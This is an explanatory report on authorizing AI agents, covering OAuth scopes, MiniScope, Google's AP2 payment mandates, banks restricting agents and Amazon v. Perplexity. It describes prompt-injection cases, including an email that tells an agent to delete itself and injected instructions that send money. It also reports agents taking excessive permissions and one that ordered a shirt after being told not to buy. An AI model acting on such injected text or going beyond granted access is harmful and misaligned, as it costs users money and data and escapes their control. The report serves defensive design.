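Even a draft-only scope would not specify who may receive the invitation. Using a permission to read files as its example, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other things that ordinary scopes leave out, including the purpose of the task, the number of uses, and an expiry when the task ends.

Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an extension of OAuth, can express some of these limits. The app sends a structured description of the action it is requesting, such as a payment of 123.50 euros to Merchant A's bank account. The authorization server shows the user the request, and the server and the bank enforce it together. The server must reject any description that contains fields it doesn't recognize.

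An equivalent request for the teacher would be "send one email to these three addresses". Google's list of Gmail scopes offers nothing like it.

Developers also have to write these descriptions carefully. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, an app lists "read" and "write" together with "contacts" and "photos". If the user agrees, the app may read and write both. An app that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate descriptions.

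A detailed request can't include facts that nobody knows yet. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", where the amount depends on a balance the agent hasn't read. The recital has the same problem, because the assistant has to check four calendars before it can name an hour. If the permission must include the hour, the assistant has to come back for approval halfway through, and a longer task could need approval at every step.

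*Beyond OAuth* proposes treating the user's instruction as the authorization. Services would allow only the operations that follow from the instruction, and no permission would remain afterwards. This could work well for the invitation, which is quite specific, but it would work less well for "sort out next week's lessons", since people could reasonably disagree about which operations follow from that.

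South and colleagues suggest having a language model turn the user's sentence into precise rules, which the user checks and ordinary software enforces. For example, a user might allow an agent to use a project's folders but not the financial ones. They recommend basing the rules on resources, such as folders, because software can list them exactly. But drafting and sending use the same mailbox, so the teacher would still need a rule about actions to separate them.

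### Giving the agent its own identity

An agent often acts under the user's identity alone, so a service's log may show that the teacher sent an email when her assistant did. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent. An existing standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), helps by defining how software can exchange one token for another, including when someone delegates authority. In the new token, one field can identify the teacher and another, called "act", can identify the assistant.

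With separate identities, the teacher could find out whether she or the assistant had sent a strange email. She could cut off the assistant without logging herself out. A service could also set limits only for agents, such as 20 emails a night, or label their messages. With such a label, Matt Robb's buyer would have known that he was talking to software.

South and colleagues propose three linked tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which states what the agent may do for her, when that permission expires, and how to check whether she has revoked it.

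The standards for giving agents this kind of access are unfinished. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), finds that existing specifications contain useful parts but no consistent way to record who is acting for whom. *AI Identity* (2026) reviews another IETF draft, on agent authentication and authorization, and concludes that it leaves key security questions open. NIST released a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February and is still working on the subject.

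An agent that clicks through websites in a browser where the teacher is logged in bypasses these controls entirely, and Google can hardly tell the agent's actions from the teacher's.

### Letting software choose the scopes

Few people have heard of calendar.freebusy, so software will usually have to choose the scopes. But agents tend to take more power than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

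MiniScope calculates the answer instead. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it wants to perform, and MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each one. It then picks the set of scopes that covers the whole plan at the lowest total cost:

minimize Σ cost(s) × x(s)

Here x(s) is 1 if the set includes scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(s) is the number of operations scope s allows. The choice of scopes isn't obvious, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations each have more than one scope that can authorize them.

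Zhu and colleagues tested language models on the same problem, using AI-written requests for ten real applications. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best set of permissions 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. The three stronger models usually chose enough access to do the job, but often chose more than it required. On tasks involving several applications, GPT-5 allowed 12% more operations than necessary on average, while the open model Qwen 3 allowed more than twice as many.

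Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use one here. MiniScope's calculation and checks added only 1% to 6% to an agent's running time, and ordinary code doesn't follow hidden instructions.

The comparison assumes that MiniScope's answer is right, which is debatable. Counting operations treats sending an email as no worse than listing folders. It also ignores whose data a scope covers, so access to public events counts the same as access to the user's own. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set is unique. For the recital, either permission to send email or permission to edit events would be enough to send an invitation, and neither includes the other. Which is safer depends on whether the teacher is more worried about unwanted emails or deleted lessons.

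The calculation is still good at finding access that serves no purpose. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to the connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025, they found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete emails, although ChatGPT described it as read-only. ChatGPT's connections have changed since then, so these figures are probably out of date.

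MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given, so if the plan includes something the user never asked for, it finds the smallest scope for that too. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by comparing each request with the task. Trusted software records the user's instruction before the agent sees it, so the agent can't reword it. A language model then judges whether each tool the agent requests is appropriate for that instruction.

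They tested this with GPT-4o on their own AI-written tasks and on a public collection called Toucan.

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions, own tasks | Needed tools approved, own tasks | Needed tools approved, Toucan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | 86% |

A job usually fails if the agent lacks even one of the tools it needs. If each of three tools has an independent 57% chance of approval, the agent gets all three only about 19% of the time (0.57³). El Helou and colleagues report a combined false refusal rate of up to 78% for three-tool tasks, close to the 81% this calculation predicts. An overnight assistant would then spend much of the night waiting for access it should already have.

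The results on Toucan were better largely because its tasks spell out each step. "Find a free hour and draft an invitation" is similarly explicit, so the teacher can probably get better results by saying what she wants done. The method also approves tools that don't belong to the task. These made up about one in five of the tools it approved on the researchers' own three-tool tasks.

### Why an agent shouldn't approve its own requests for access

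The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. This is sensible, but it means agents will routinely ask for wider access. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues found that MiniScope had to prompt the user on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

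If the agent can approve its own routine requests for extra access, the limits on its access won't stop it when it has misunderstood its task, because the same misunderstanding will make the extra access seem necessary.

Zhu and colleagues describe an attack in which a user asks an agent to answer an email about an event, and the email contains a hidden instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. Because the agent has no permission to delete, MiniScope asks the user, who refuses. If the agent could approve its own request, the hidden instruction would have been enough to get the permission.

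In the example, MiniScope asks for permission to send and delete in a single request. The user expects the request to send but could easily miss the one to delete, so it would be better to ask for each permission separately and quote the instruction that made it necessary. MiniScope also can't stop an attack that stays within a scope the user has already granted. If the agent may send email, hidden text can still change the recipient.

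Wider access deserves more caution than a single action because it affects everything the agent does afterwards. If a leftover permission to send email has a one in a thousand chance each night of leading to a $500 mistake, the expected loss is 50 cents for one night and about $45 for 90 nights. When the agent requests approval, it should therefore state how long the access will last, and by default, access should end when the task does.

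The request also has to reach the user in a way the agent can't interfere with. An assistant that controls a browser where the teacher is logged in might itself be able to press "Allow" on Google's consent screen. Requiring her to approve the request with a passkey on her phone would prevent this.

The same rule should apply when one agent hands work to another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the combinations of actions that the agent may not perform. When two scopes combine through delegation, the result is

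(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second agent may do only what both scopes permit, and it must obey every prohibition in either. Suppose the teacher's assistant may read free times and save drafts, and it passes the invitation to a writing agent that can save drafts and send email. While working on her task, the writing agent may only save drafts. The teacher could also forbid the combination of reading the pupil list and emailing an outsider, which would have stopped the timetable with the phone numbers from being emailed. But these rules apply to types of action, so they can't allow drafting and forbid sending if the software treats both as one type, as Google's scope does.

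A service may not always recognize a request for wider access. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that no standard way exists to compare two detailed authorization requests, so each service has to define what counts as "more". A later draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), would let a service report that an app's authorization is insufficient and how to fix it. This would reduce the assistant's guesswork, as long as the fix involves asking the user.

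If the assistant finds at two in the morning that it can't save a draft, it should keep the text in its own app and ask the teacher for access at seven, since the teacher loses almost nothing by waiting.

### What revocation does to a running task

Revoking access prevents the app from renewing its token, but it may not stop the agent immediately. Some services accept an existing access token until it expires, so the agent could keep using the account for most of an hour. In an emergency, the user also needs a way to stop the agent itself.

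Revoking access also doesn't undo what the assistant has already done. Suppose the teacher had let it send three colleagues separate invitations, and she revokes its access after the second. Two colleagues now expect a meeting that the third hasn't heard about, and the assistant can no longer write to any of them. Its app should record what it has finished so that she can take over. If she only wants to check something, a pause button would be better because the assistant could continue afterwards.

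Access that the assistant has passed on to other agents is harder to revoke. Some tokens let their holder make a more limited copy without contacting the service that issued the original. This is fast, but the issuer may not know the copies exist, and South's OpenID paper calls revoking them a largely unsolved problem. With token exchange, each new agent has to get its token from the authorization server, which takes longer but gives the user one place to cut off access. Services can also notify one another of revocations almost immediately if they all support a common notification system.

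An agent may also have access by more than one route. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which revoking one link does not end an agent's access if another valid route remains. Suppose the teacher's assistant uses a scheduling agent that her music school has also authorized to see her calendar. If she revokes only the link through her assistant, the scheduling agent can still see the calendar through the school. The school may need this, but she could easily believe she had ended the agent's access, so the revocation screen should list any remaining routes.

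Because revocation can be slow, South also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. For the recital, the teacher could approve the draft in the morning and grant permission to send one email to three addresses. That permission would end once the assistant sent the email, so the teacher wouldn't need to revoke it.

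## Buying while the user is absent: Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Permission to send one email to three addresses works because the teacher knows the addresses in advance. Purchases are harder to approve, since she may have to agree before anyone knows the exact price or whether the item will be available. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for recording such an agreement so that a shop and a payment company can check it.

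Google announced AP2 in September 2025. The current version, 0.2, adds payments while the user is away. Google's example is buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Google has donated the protocol to an industry standards group. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) said it would develop payment specifications based on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, so the details may still change.

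### Who signs what

A mandate is a digitally signed statement of what the user allows. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and the agent shows it to the companies that handle the payment. A merchant that leaves payment to another company therefore doesn't have to learn how much the user is willing to spend. Knowing that amount might tempt the merchant to raise the price.

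Each mandate can be closed, meaning that it approves one exact purchase, or open, meaning that it sets limits for a purchase still to come. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns the signatures as follows:

| Document | Purchase approved on the spot | Purchase authorized in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates (the limits) | Not needed | The user |
| Cart with items and price | The merchant | The merchant |
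| Closed mandates (the exact purchase) | The user | The agent, with its own key |
| Receipts | The merchant and its payment processor | The same |

The user signs through a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model. It shows the terms and asks for something like a fingerprint. The signing key may belong to a digital credential she holds, or the agent's company may sign for her once she has agreed.

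An open mandate also names the agent's key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it. AP2 assumes nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats the agent as a possible attacker. The companies involved therefore have to check mandates with ordinary code.

### Two concert tickets

Suppose the piano teacher wants to hear a visiting pianist on Friday week. Tickets go on sale at ten tomorrow morning, when she will be teaching. She tells her assistant, "Get two tickets, at most $120 each, when sales open." With AP2, the purchase would go like this:

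1. At 11 p.m. the assistant drafts the open mandates. They allow two tickets for that concert, from the hall's box office, on her usual card, for up to $240 in total.
2. Her phone shows her these terms. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the phone signs them.
3. At 10 a.m. the assistant puts two tickets in a cart. The box office signs the cart, which comes to $118 a ticket with fees, or $236.
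4. The assistant signs the closed mandates. Both contain a digest of the cart, so they don't work for any other purchase.
5. Her wallet provider compares the payment with her limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The assistant gives the token and the Checkout Mandates to the box office, which checks the tickets against her limits and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks the Payment Mandates too.
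7. The box office and the processor return signed receipts.

The $240 in the first step isn't quite what she asked for. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists a limit on the total payment but none on the price of a single item, so one ticket at $150 and another at $90 would pass. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a company that doesn't recognize a limit must treat it as failed, so a per-ticket cap works only where everyone involved supports it.

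Describing the tickets may also be difficult. AP2 identifies acceptable items by codes such as product numbers, which the box office may not have published the night before. If the merchant isn't sure what the user wants, it can require her to come back and confirm. One of Google's examples is a request for seats "close to the main stage", which AP2 can enforce only if somebody lists every acceptable seat. Otherwise, the agent decides which seats are close enough.

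### When fees push the price to $131

If fees bring the price to $131 a ticket, the total is $262, $22 over the limit. The assistant should notice and stop. If it goes ahead anyway, the wallet provider has to refuse the payment, because ordinary code compares the total with the limit and doesn't consider the assistant's reasons.

What happens next is less clear. AP2 has one error for when the mandate doesn't cover the purchase, which ends the attempt. Another, for when a company can't confirm that the purchase meets the limits, can bring the user back to approve it directly. A price over the limit seems to belong under the first error, but the second would be far more useful to someone who might be willing to pay $22 more.

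The assistant can still ask her to approve the $262 as a new purchase. Suppose each ticket is worth $160 to her and there is a 50% chance that she answers before the cart expires. Buying both tickets would leave her 2 × ($160 − $131) = $58 better off, so asking is worth $29 on average, which probably justifies interrupting a piano lesson for a few seconds.

It would have been better to settle this the night before, because "at most $120 each" could mean with or without fees. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, so the phone could have shown "up to $240 in total, including fees". If she had meant $120 before fees, she could have raised the limit to $270 then.

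### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed the text and that it hasn't changed since. The digests connect the limits, the cart and the payment, so anyone with all the records can later confirm that the teacher's phone approved up to $240 and that she paid $236 for these tickets.

None of this proves that she read the terms or that they match what she said. The assistant drafts the mandates, and the specification doesn't cover how the assistant works out what the user wants. If it writes down the Saturday concert instead of the Friday one and she approves with her fingerprint without noticing, every signature will be valid but the tickets will be for the wrong night. The standard fields don't include her original words, so no one could detect the mistake from the mandates alone.

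If the agent's company signs for its users, the signature proves even less. It shows only that the company says the user agreed, and the shop and the payment companies have to trust the company.

### Records without a refund

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an analysis by the researcher Aashis Luitel, starts with a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

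Luitel argues that accountability needs five things:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task;
- limits specific to that task;
- a way to connect the records of one transaction across companies;
- a check before each action;
- records that reveal later changes.

AP2 provides much of this for the payment itself. At a shop that requires a mandate, it should prevent the shirt purchase, because the user never signed one. But it can't help if the agent uses the ordinary checkout with a saved card. It could also fail if the user had signed a reusable mandate for clothes last month and it was still active, because the order would then pass every check despite today's instruction.

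Once the agent has bought the shirt, the records don't entitle anyone to a refund. Google's documentation describes them as evidence that a card network can compare with the customer's complaint, and the specification doesn't cover how disputes are resolved. The buyer may also have trouble getting the evidence. The specification calls for the Checkout Mandate to come from the agent's side or the merchant, the two parties she is most likely to be arguing with, and it doesn't yet include an automatic way to retrieve the mandate.

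The evidence can also work against the teacher. According to Evidora (2026), a vendor's blog, Visa has confirmed that its zero-liability guarantee covers purchases started by AI agents. The bank then has to decide whether the customer delegated this purchase, when, and with what limits. She has a strong case if the agent spent $262 under a $240 mandate, but if it bought terrible seats for $236, her signature on the mandate is evidence for the box office.

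### Who bears the loss

The law on these purchases is unsettled. In the US, agents can probably make binding purchases for their users even when no human reviews them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The law firm Pinsent Masons relies on general principles of agency, under which a contract binds the customer only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. A valid login may create apparent authority by leading a shop to reasonably believe that the agent has permission to buy.

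PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that the type of card also matters. For debit cards, the US rule Regulation E generally doesn't count a payment as unauthorized if it was made by a person the customer gave access to the account, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It isn't settled whether software counts as such a person. For credit cards, Regulation Z also lets customers dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or the seller didn't deliver as agreed. A credit card customer who refuses the unwanted shirt at the door may therefore have a better argument than one who opens the parcel.

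A New York enforcement attorney on the panel PYMNTS covered said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This rule is sensible for the shirt, since the provider had the instruction and was best placed to enforce it. It's harder to apply to the concert, where the provider could reply that the teacher approved the wrong night herself. A customer might also argue that the provider was legally her agent and owed her a duty to act in her interests. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* considers this argument possible but uncertain.

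### When payment law requires a person to confirm

Payment law already requires people to confirm some payments, mainly to stop thieves. The EU's rules on strong customer authentication normally require two kinds of proof for an online payment, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lists the exceptions. The Reserve Bank of India set limits for recurring payments in 2022 and raised them for three categories in December 2023.

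| Payment | When the person confirms | What can go through without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| EU: small online payment | Once unconfirmed payments pass €100 in total or five in a row | Up to €30 each |
| EU: recurring payment | When starting or changing the series | Later payments of the same amount to the same payee |
| EU: trusted payee | When adding the payee to a list | Payments to that payee |
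| EU: low-risk online payment | Above the payment provider's limit | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on its fraud rate |
| India: recurring payment | When registering, and above the limit | Up to ₹15,000, or ₹100,000 for insurance, mutual funds and credit card bills |

These exceptions are optional, so a European bank may still ask. India also requires a notice at least 24 hours before each recurring charge, which gives the customer time to cancel. An overnight agent could give similar notice before paying for a subscription, but not before buying tickets that sell out in ten minutes.

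If the concert tickets cost €240, the purchase would exceed the €30 limit. It could fit the low-risk exception only if the provider's card fraud rate was no more than 0.06%. Otherwise the teacher would have to authenticate the payment. Her approval from the night before may not be enough, because it covered a price range and EU rules require an exact amount.

European law handles some of these cases by letting a customer authenticate once and a merchant charge the card later. The customer can then claim a refund within eight weeks if the agreement didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. But a buyer who signed an agreement with a €240 cap would struggle to argue that a €236 charge was unexpected.

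According to CMS's *AI shopping agents*, UK consumer law requires online sellers to show the product's main characteristics and total price directly before the order, and consumers to explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay. A mandate signed eleven hours earlier, before the final price exists, doesn't fit these requirements well. The same rules usually let consumers cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days, regardless of who chose them. The user could return the unwanted shirt, but the right to cancel doesn't cover tickets for a concert on a fixed date.

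The thresholds are a poor guide to when an agent should ask. A bank allows a €30 payment without confirmation because it can tolerate theft on that scale, but the agent may still have chosen the wrong music stand. The EU's running total is more useful because several small payments can matter even when each one is trivial.

Proposals in 2026 for agents' purchases focus on proof of what users authorized and what agents did, rather than on amounts. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip cards, has released for comment a draft framework that would let the companies in a card payment find out what the customer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST to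 identify or develop standards for verifying delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

### What spending limits can replace

Limits are most useful when the user could lose a lot by waiting. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assistant has picked the wrong concert, and a 90% chance that the teacher would notice the mistake if asked. Asking her at ten, before it pays $236, would save her 0.05 × 0.9 × $236, or about $11 on average. But if waiting for her answer has a 30% chance of losing the tickets, which are worth $84 more to her than they cost, she would lose 0.3 × $84, or about $25 on average. The assistant should therefore buy the tickets immediately, within the limits she signed, and the date should be checked the night before.

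| Limit | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Paying too much | The wrong item at a good price |
| Merchant | Buying from an unknown seller | A bad choice from a familiar one |
| Frequency and total budget | Many small purchases adding up | One bad purchase within the budget |
| Time | Buying after the need has passed | A mistake made promptly |

A list of acceptable products can catch a wrong item, and AP2's version also rejects extra items in the cart, such as ticket insurance. But if the assistant compiles the list, it may include the same mistake it would have made when buying, so the user should see product names and dates when she signs.

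**A non-refundable fare.** A price cap can make this mistake more likely. Suppose the teacher allows $250 for a flight to a music festival. A non-refundable ticket costs $180 and a refundable one $230, so both are under the cap. The non-refundable ticket saves $50, but if there is a 40% chance that the festival changes its date, the expected loss is $72. She may be the only one who knows that the date is uncertain, so the assistant should ask her before buying.

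AP2 has no standard limit on refund terms, although its sample cart includes the shop's return policy. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a newer standard aimed at this gap. The standard records the terms an agent accepted before buying and halts higher-risk choices until a person approves. PYMNTS points out that someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it.

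An AP2 mandate normally covers one purchase, but the user can make it reusable. If she allows purchases of up to $20 on demand and sets no total budget, the assistant could place fifteen $20 orders overnight and spend $300. A total budget of $60 would stop it after three $20 orders.

A budget works only if someone reliable tracks the spending. Under AP2, the agent's software is not supposed to use one mandate for overlapping purchases, but payment companies "may" reject such purchases and don't have to. This is odd because the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker. If nobody else checks, a hijacked assistant could submit two carts at once and spend $480 under a $240 mandate. The wallet provider should be required to refuse the second cart.

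AP2 defines the single-purchase limit in cents, although its own example uses the figure 100.50. Its example of a total budget appears to be in dollars. A developer who entered 24000 for both could set a $240 limit on each purchase and a $24,000 budget, so the phone should display the amounts as the payment company will read them.

Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting* recommends tighter limits as agents gain autonomy, including approved lists, budgets and a way to shut the agent off. For the studio's music stands, the teacher could approve two familiar shops, a $60 budget, an expiry at 7 a.m. and, if the shops support that limit, only goods she can return. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant orders the wrong stand, an 80% chance that she would notice the mistake if asked, and a $6 cost to return it. Asking would save 48 cents on average, which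 is less than the 50-cent cost of interrupting her, so the assistant can place the order while she sleeps.

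## Logging in to a bank with the customer's password

The piano teacher's assistant can order music stands under a $60 budget she has signed. If she gives it her online banking password to pay the studio's bills, that budget no longer protects her. The assistant could read years of statements, empty her savings, or change the phone number the bank uses to reach her. In October 2026, several of the largest US banks said they would restrict or block agents that customers let into their accounts.

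### What the banks reported

In *Scoop*, published on the news site Axios on October 22, Mills (2026) wrote that major banks were detecting outside AI agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a login, which breaks most banks' rules. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centers or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

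The report gives few details. Mills names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, and Citi among those restricting agents. Mills says that "some" banks knew of unauthorized access, but not which or how many. The claims come from unnamed people, who don't describe a particular transfer, give an amount of money or name an agent. Morgan Stanley said on the record that it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Even TechRadar's opinion piece *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* says there is no confirmed epidemic of emptied accounts.

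A bank also can't easily tell whether an agent disobeyed its user, because it sees the transfer but not the instruction. Mills's sources said many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. So the report is reasonable evidence that agents are entering accounts, but weak evidence of how often they go beyond what customers asked for.

According to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its digital banking platforms, though customers can still give certain data-sharing companies limited, read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes, and it believes a human should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan said it would block agents too.

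Bank of America has also told customers to stop sharing their banking passwords with AI agents (Collins, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*, October 28, 2026). A Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers shouldn't give their usernames and passwords to anyone.

Mills quotes no agent maker or consumer group in reply. Meta's earlier assurance that Muse can't see the passwords it uses doesn't address the banks' main worry about what an agent does after logging in. Banks and agent makers may be cooperating more than the reports suggest. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, writes that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design an official way for Meta's agents to get access.

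### Why a shared password defeats a check-in

A bank treats whoever enters the right password as the customer. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports a warning from conference panelists that banks had built their fraud defenses for humans, not for agents using a customer's own credentials. If the bank doesn't know an agent is making a transfer, it can't apply a stricter rule to agents, such as asking the customer before any payment to someone new.

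The bank also can't limit the agent to viewing the account, as it could with an access token. The agent may only need to check whether a parent has paid, but the password lets it send money too.

A bank may also send a confirmation somewhere the assistant can read it. Suppose the bank emails the teacher a six-digit code before a large transfer. Her assistant reads her email, so it can enter the code, and the bank will believe she approved the transfer. A request to her phone's banking app is much safer, provided the assistant can't operate the phone or register a new one. But the bank has to send that request for every risky transfer, including those she makes herself, because it can't tell which ones the assistant made.

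The customer can end the agent's access by changing her password, but that may not close a session that is already open. She also has to do it before the agent changes the password or the recovery details.

Giving an agent its own account is safer than sharing a password. American Banker describes separate accounts for agents at the brokerage Robinhood. These accounts isolate the agent's money, set limits and include a kill switch. The customer still bears the risk, but it is much smaller.

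| | Shared password | Read-only connection | Separate account for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank sees | What looks like the customer | A connected app | The agent |
| What the agent can do | Nearly everything the customer can | Read the data she shares | Use the money in that account |
| What she could lose | Whatever is in her accounts | Her financial privacy | The money she put in |
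| How she stops it | Changes the password and closes open sessions | Disconnects the app | Uses the kill switch |

If the teacher wants her assistant to pay small bills at night, she could put $200 in a separate account. A mistake or a prompt injection could then cost her at most $200, as long as the account can't be overdrawn or automatically refilled from her savings.

### Who bears the loss

Regulation E covers online transfers as well as debit cards, and it normally protects people whose passwords are stolen. If the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500, and she can lose more if she doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

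Those caps don't apply to transfers by someone the customer gave access to, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable until then even if the person exceeds the authority she gave, such as a relative who borrows her card to withdraw $50 and takes $500. Beliūnas argues that sharing a password with an agent shifts losses to the customer in the same way.

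That reading is plausible, but agents don't fit the rule neatly. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so the software itself probably doesn't qualify. There are at least two ways to apply the rule:

- **The agent's company made the transfer.** The customer gave that company her password, so the exclusion applies and she bears the loss.
- **The customer made the transfer, using the agent as a tool.** An unauthorized transfer has to come from someone other than the customer, so she bears the loss here too.

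Her case is stronger if a thief caused the transfer. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant send $1,500 to a stranger. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized when someone obtained the means of access through fraud, and she could argue that the thief obtained it by deceiving her assistant. The bank could answer that the thief never had her password and that she gave it to the assistant willingly. The rule doesn't clearly settle who is right.

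The bank's terms alone don't settle the matter, because customers can't waive the protections of the statute behind Regulation E. If an agent misbehaves, the teacher should change her password and tell the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorized. Telling the bank may protect her against later transfers even if the new password doesn't lock the agent out.

### The unfinished rule on sharing financial data

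A customer wouldn't need to share her password if the bank had to give her agent a proper connection. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial regulation law, gives consumers a right to their own financial data. The act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual, though Congress presumably had human agents and companies in mind.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a detailed rule under that section in October 2024. It would have required banks to share data with companies the customer authorizes, through a connection that doesn't use her password. Banks sued, and in August 2025 the bureau reopened the rule, asking among other things who may count as a consumer's representative. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule during the review. The bureau may have acted since,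 but the banks' October 2026 restrictions show that access still depends heavily on each bank's policy. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* treats the banks' lobbying and lawsuits over the rule as part of a longer effort to keep control of customer data.

Even if fully in force, the 2024 rule would mainly help an agent read account data. It wouldn't require a bank to carry out transfers that an agent requests, so a bank could share the teacher's balance and still insist that she make the payment herself.

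### Whose permission counts: Amazon against Perplexity

The banks' position raises the broader question of whether a service can stop a customer from having software do what she may do herself in her own account. The leading US case on this question is about shopping.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that it had secretly accessed customer accounts and disguised automated activity as human browsing, according to Retail Systems' *Amazon sues Perplexity over agent-led shopping on its marketplace*. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument in the complaint that trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful. Perplexity replied that Amazon was denying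 customers the right to have "an assistant or an employee" act for them, according to Customer Experience Dive.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had a useful precedent in a 2016 case between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures. The appeals court in that case held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have voluntarily shared their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026 a district court accepted Amazon's argument and temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts.

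On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the technical facts on which the decision turned:

1. The user tells the Assistant to find an item.
2. Comet, running on the user's computer, loads the page from Amazon.
3. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
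4. The servers send back instructions on where to click.
5. Comet carries them out on the user's computer.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The judges treated the Assistant as a tool and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. In the Power Ventures case, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook.

The decision doesn't settle whether a user's permission is always enough. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the court assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success on the evidence so far, and left open claims based on contract. The court also allowed that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly.

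That exception could matter a great deal for overnight agents. Comet works only when the user's computer is on, but Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers contact the store or the bank directly. Meta may therefore not be able to rely on the argument that worked for Perplexity.

The ruling may also hurt customers. If a court applied the same reasoning to Regulation E, it would treat the customer as having made every transfer her agent makes, including mistaken ones. A court might well refuse, because the two laws have different wording and purposes. Still, a customer would have some trouble arguing that her agent acted as a separate party when it lost her money if she had already argued that it was only a tool for logging in.

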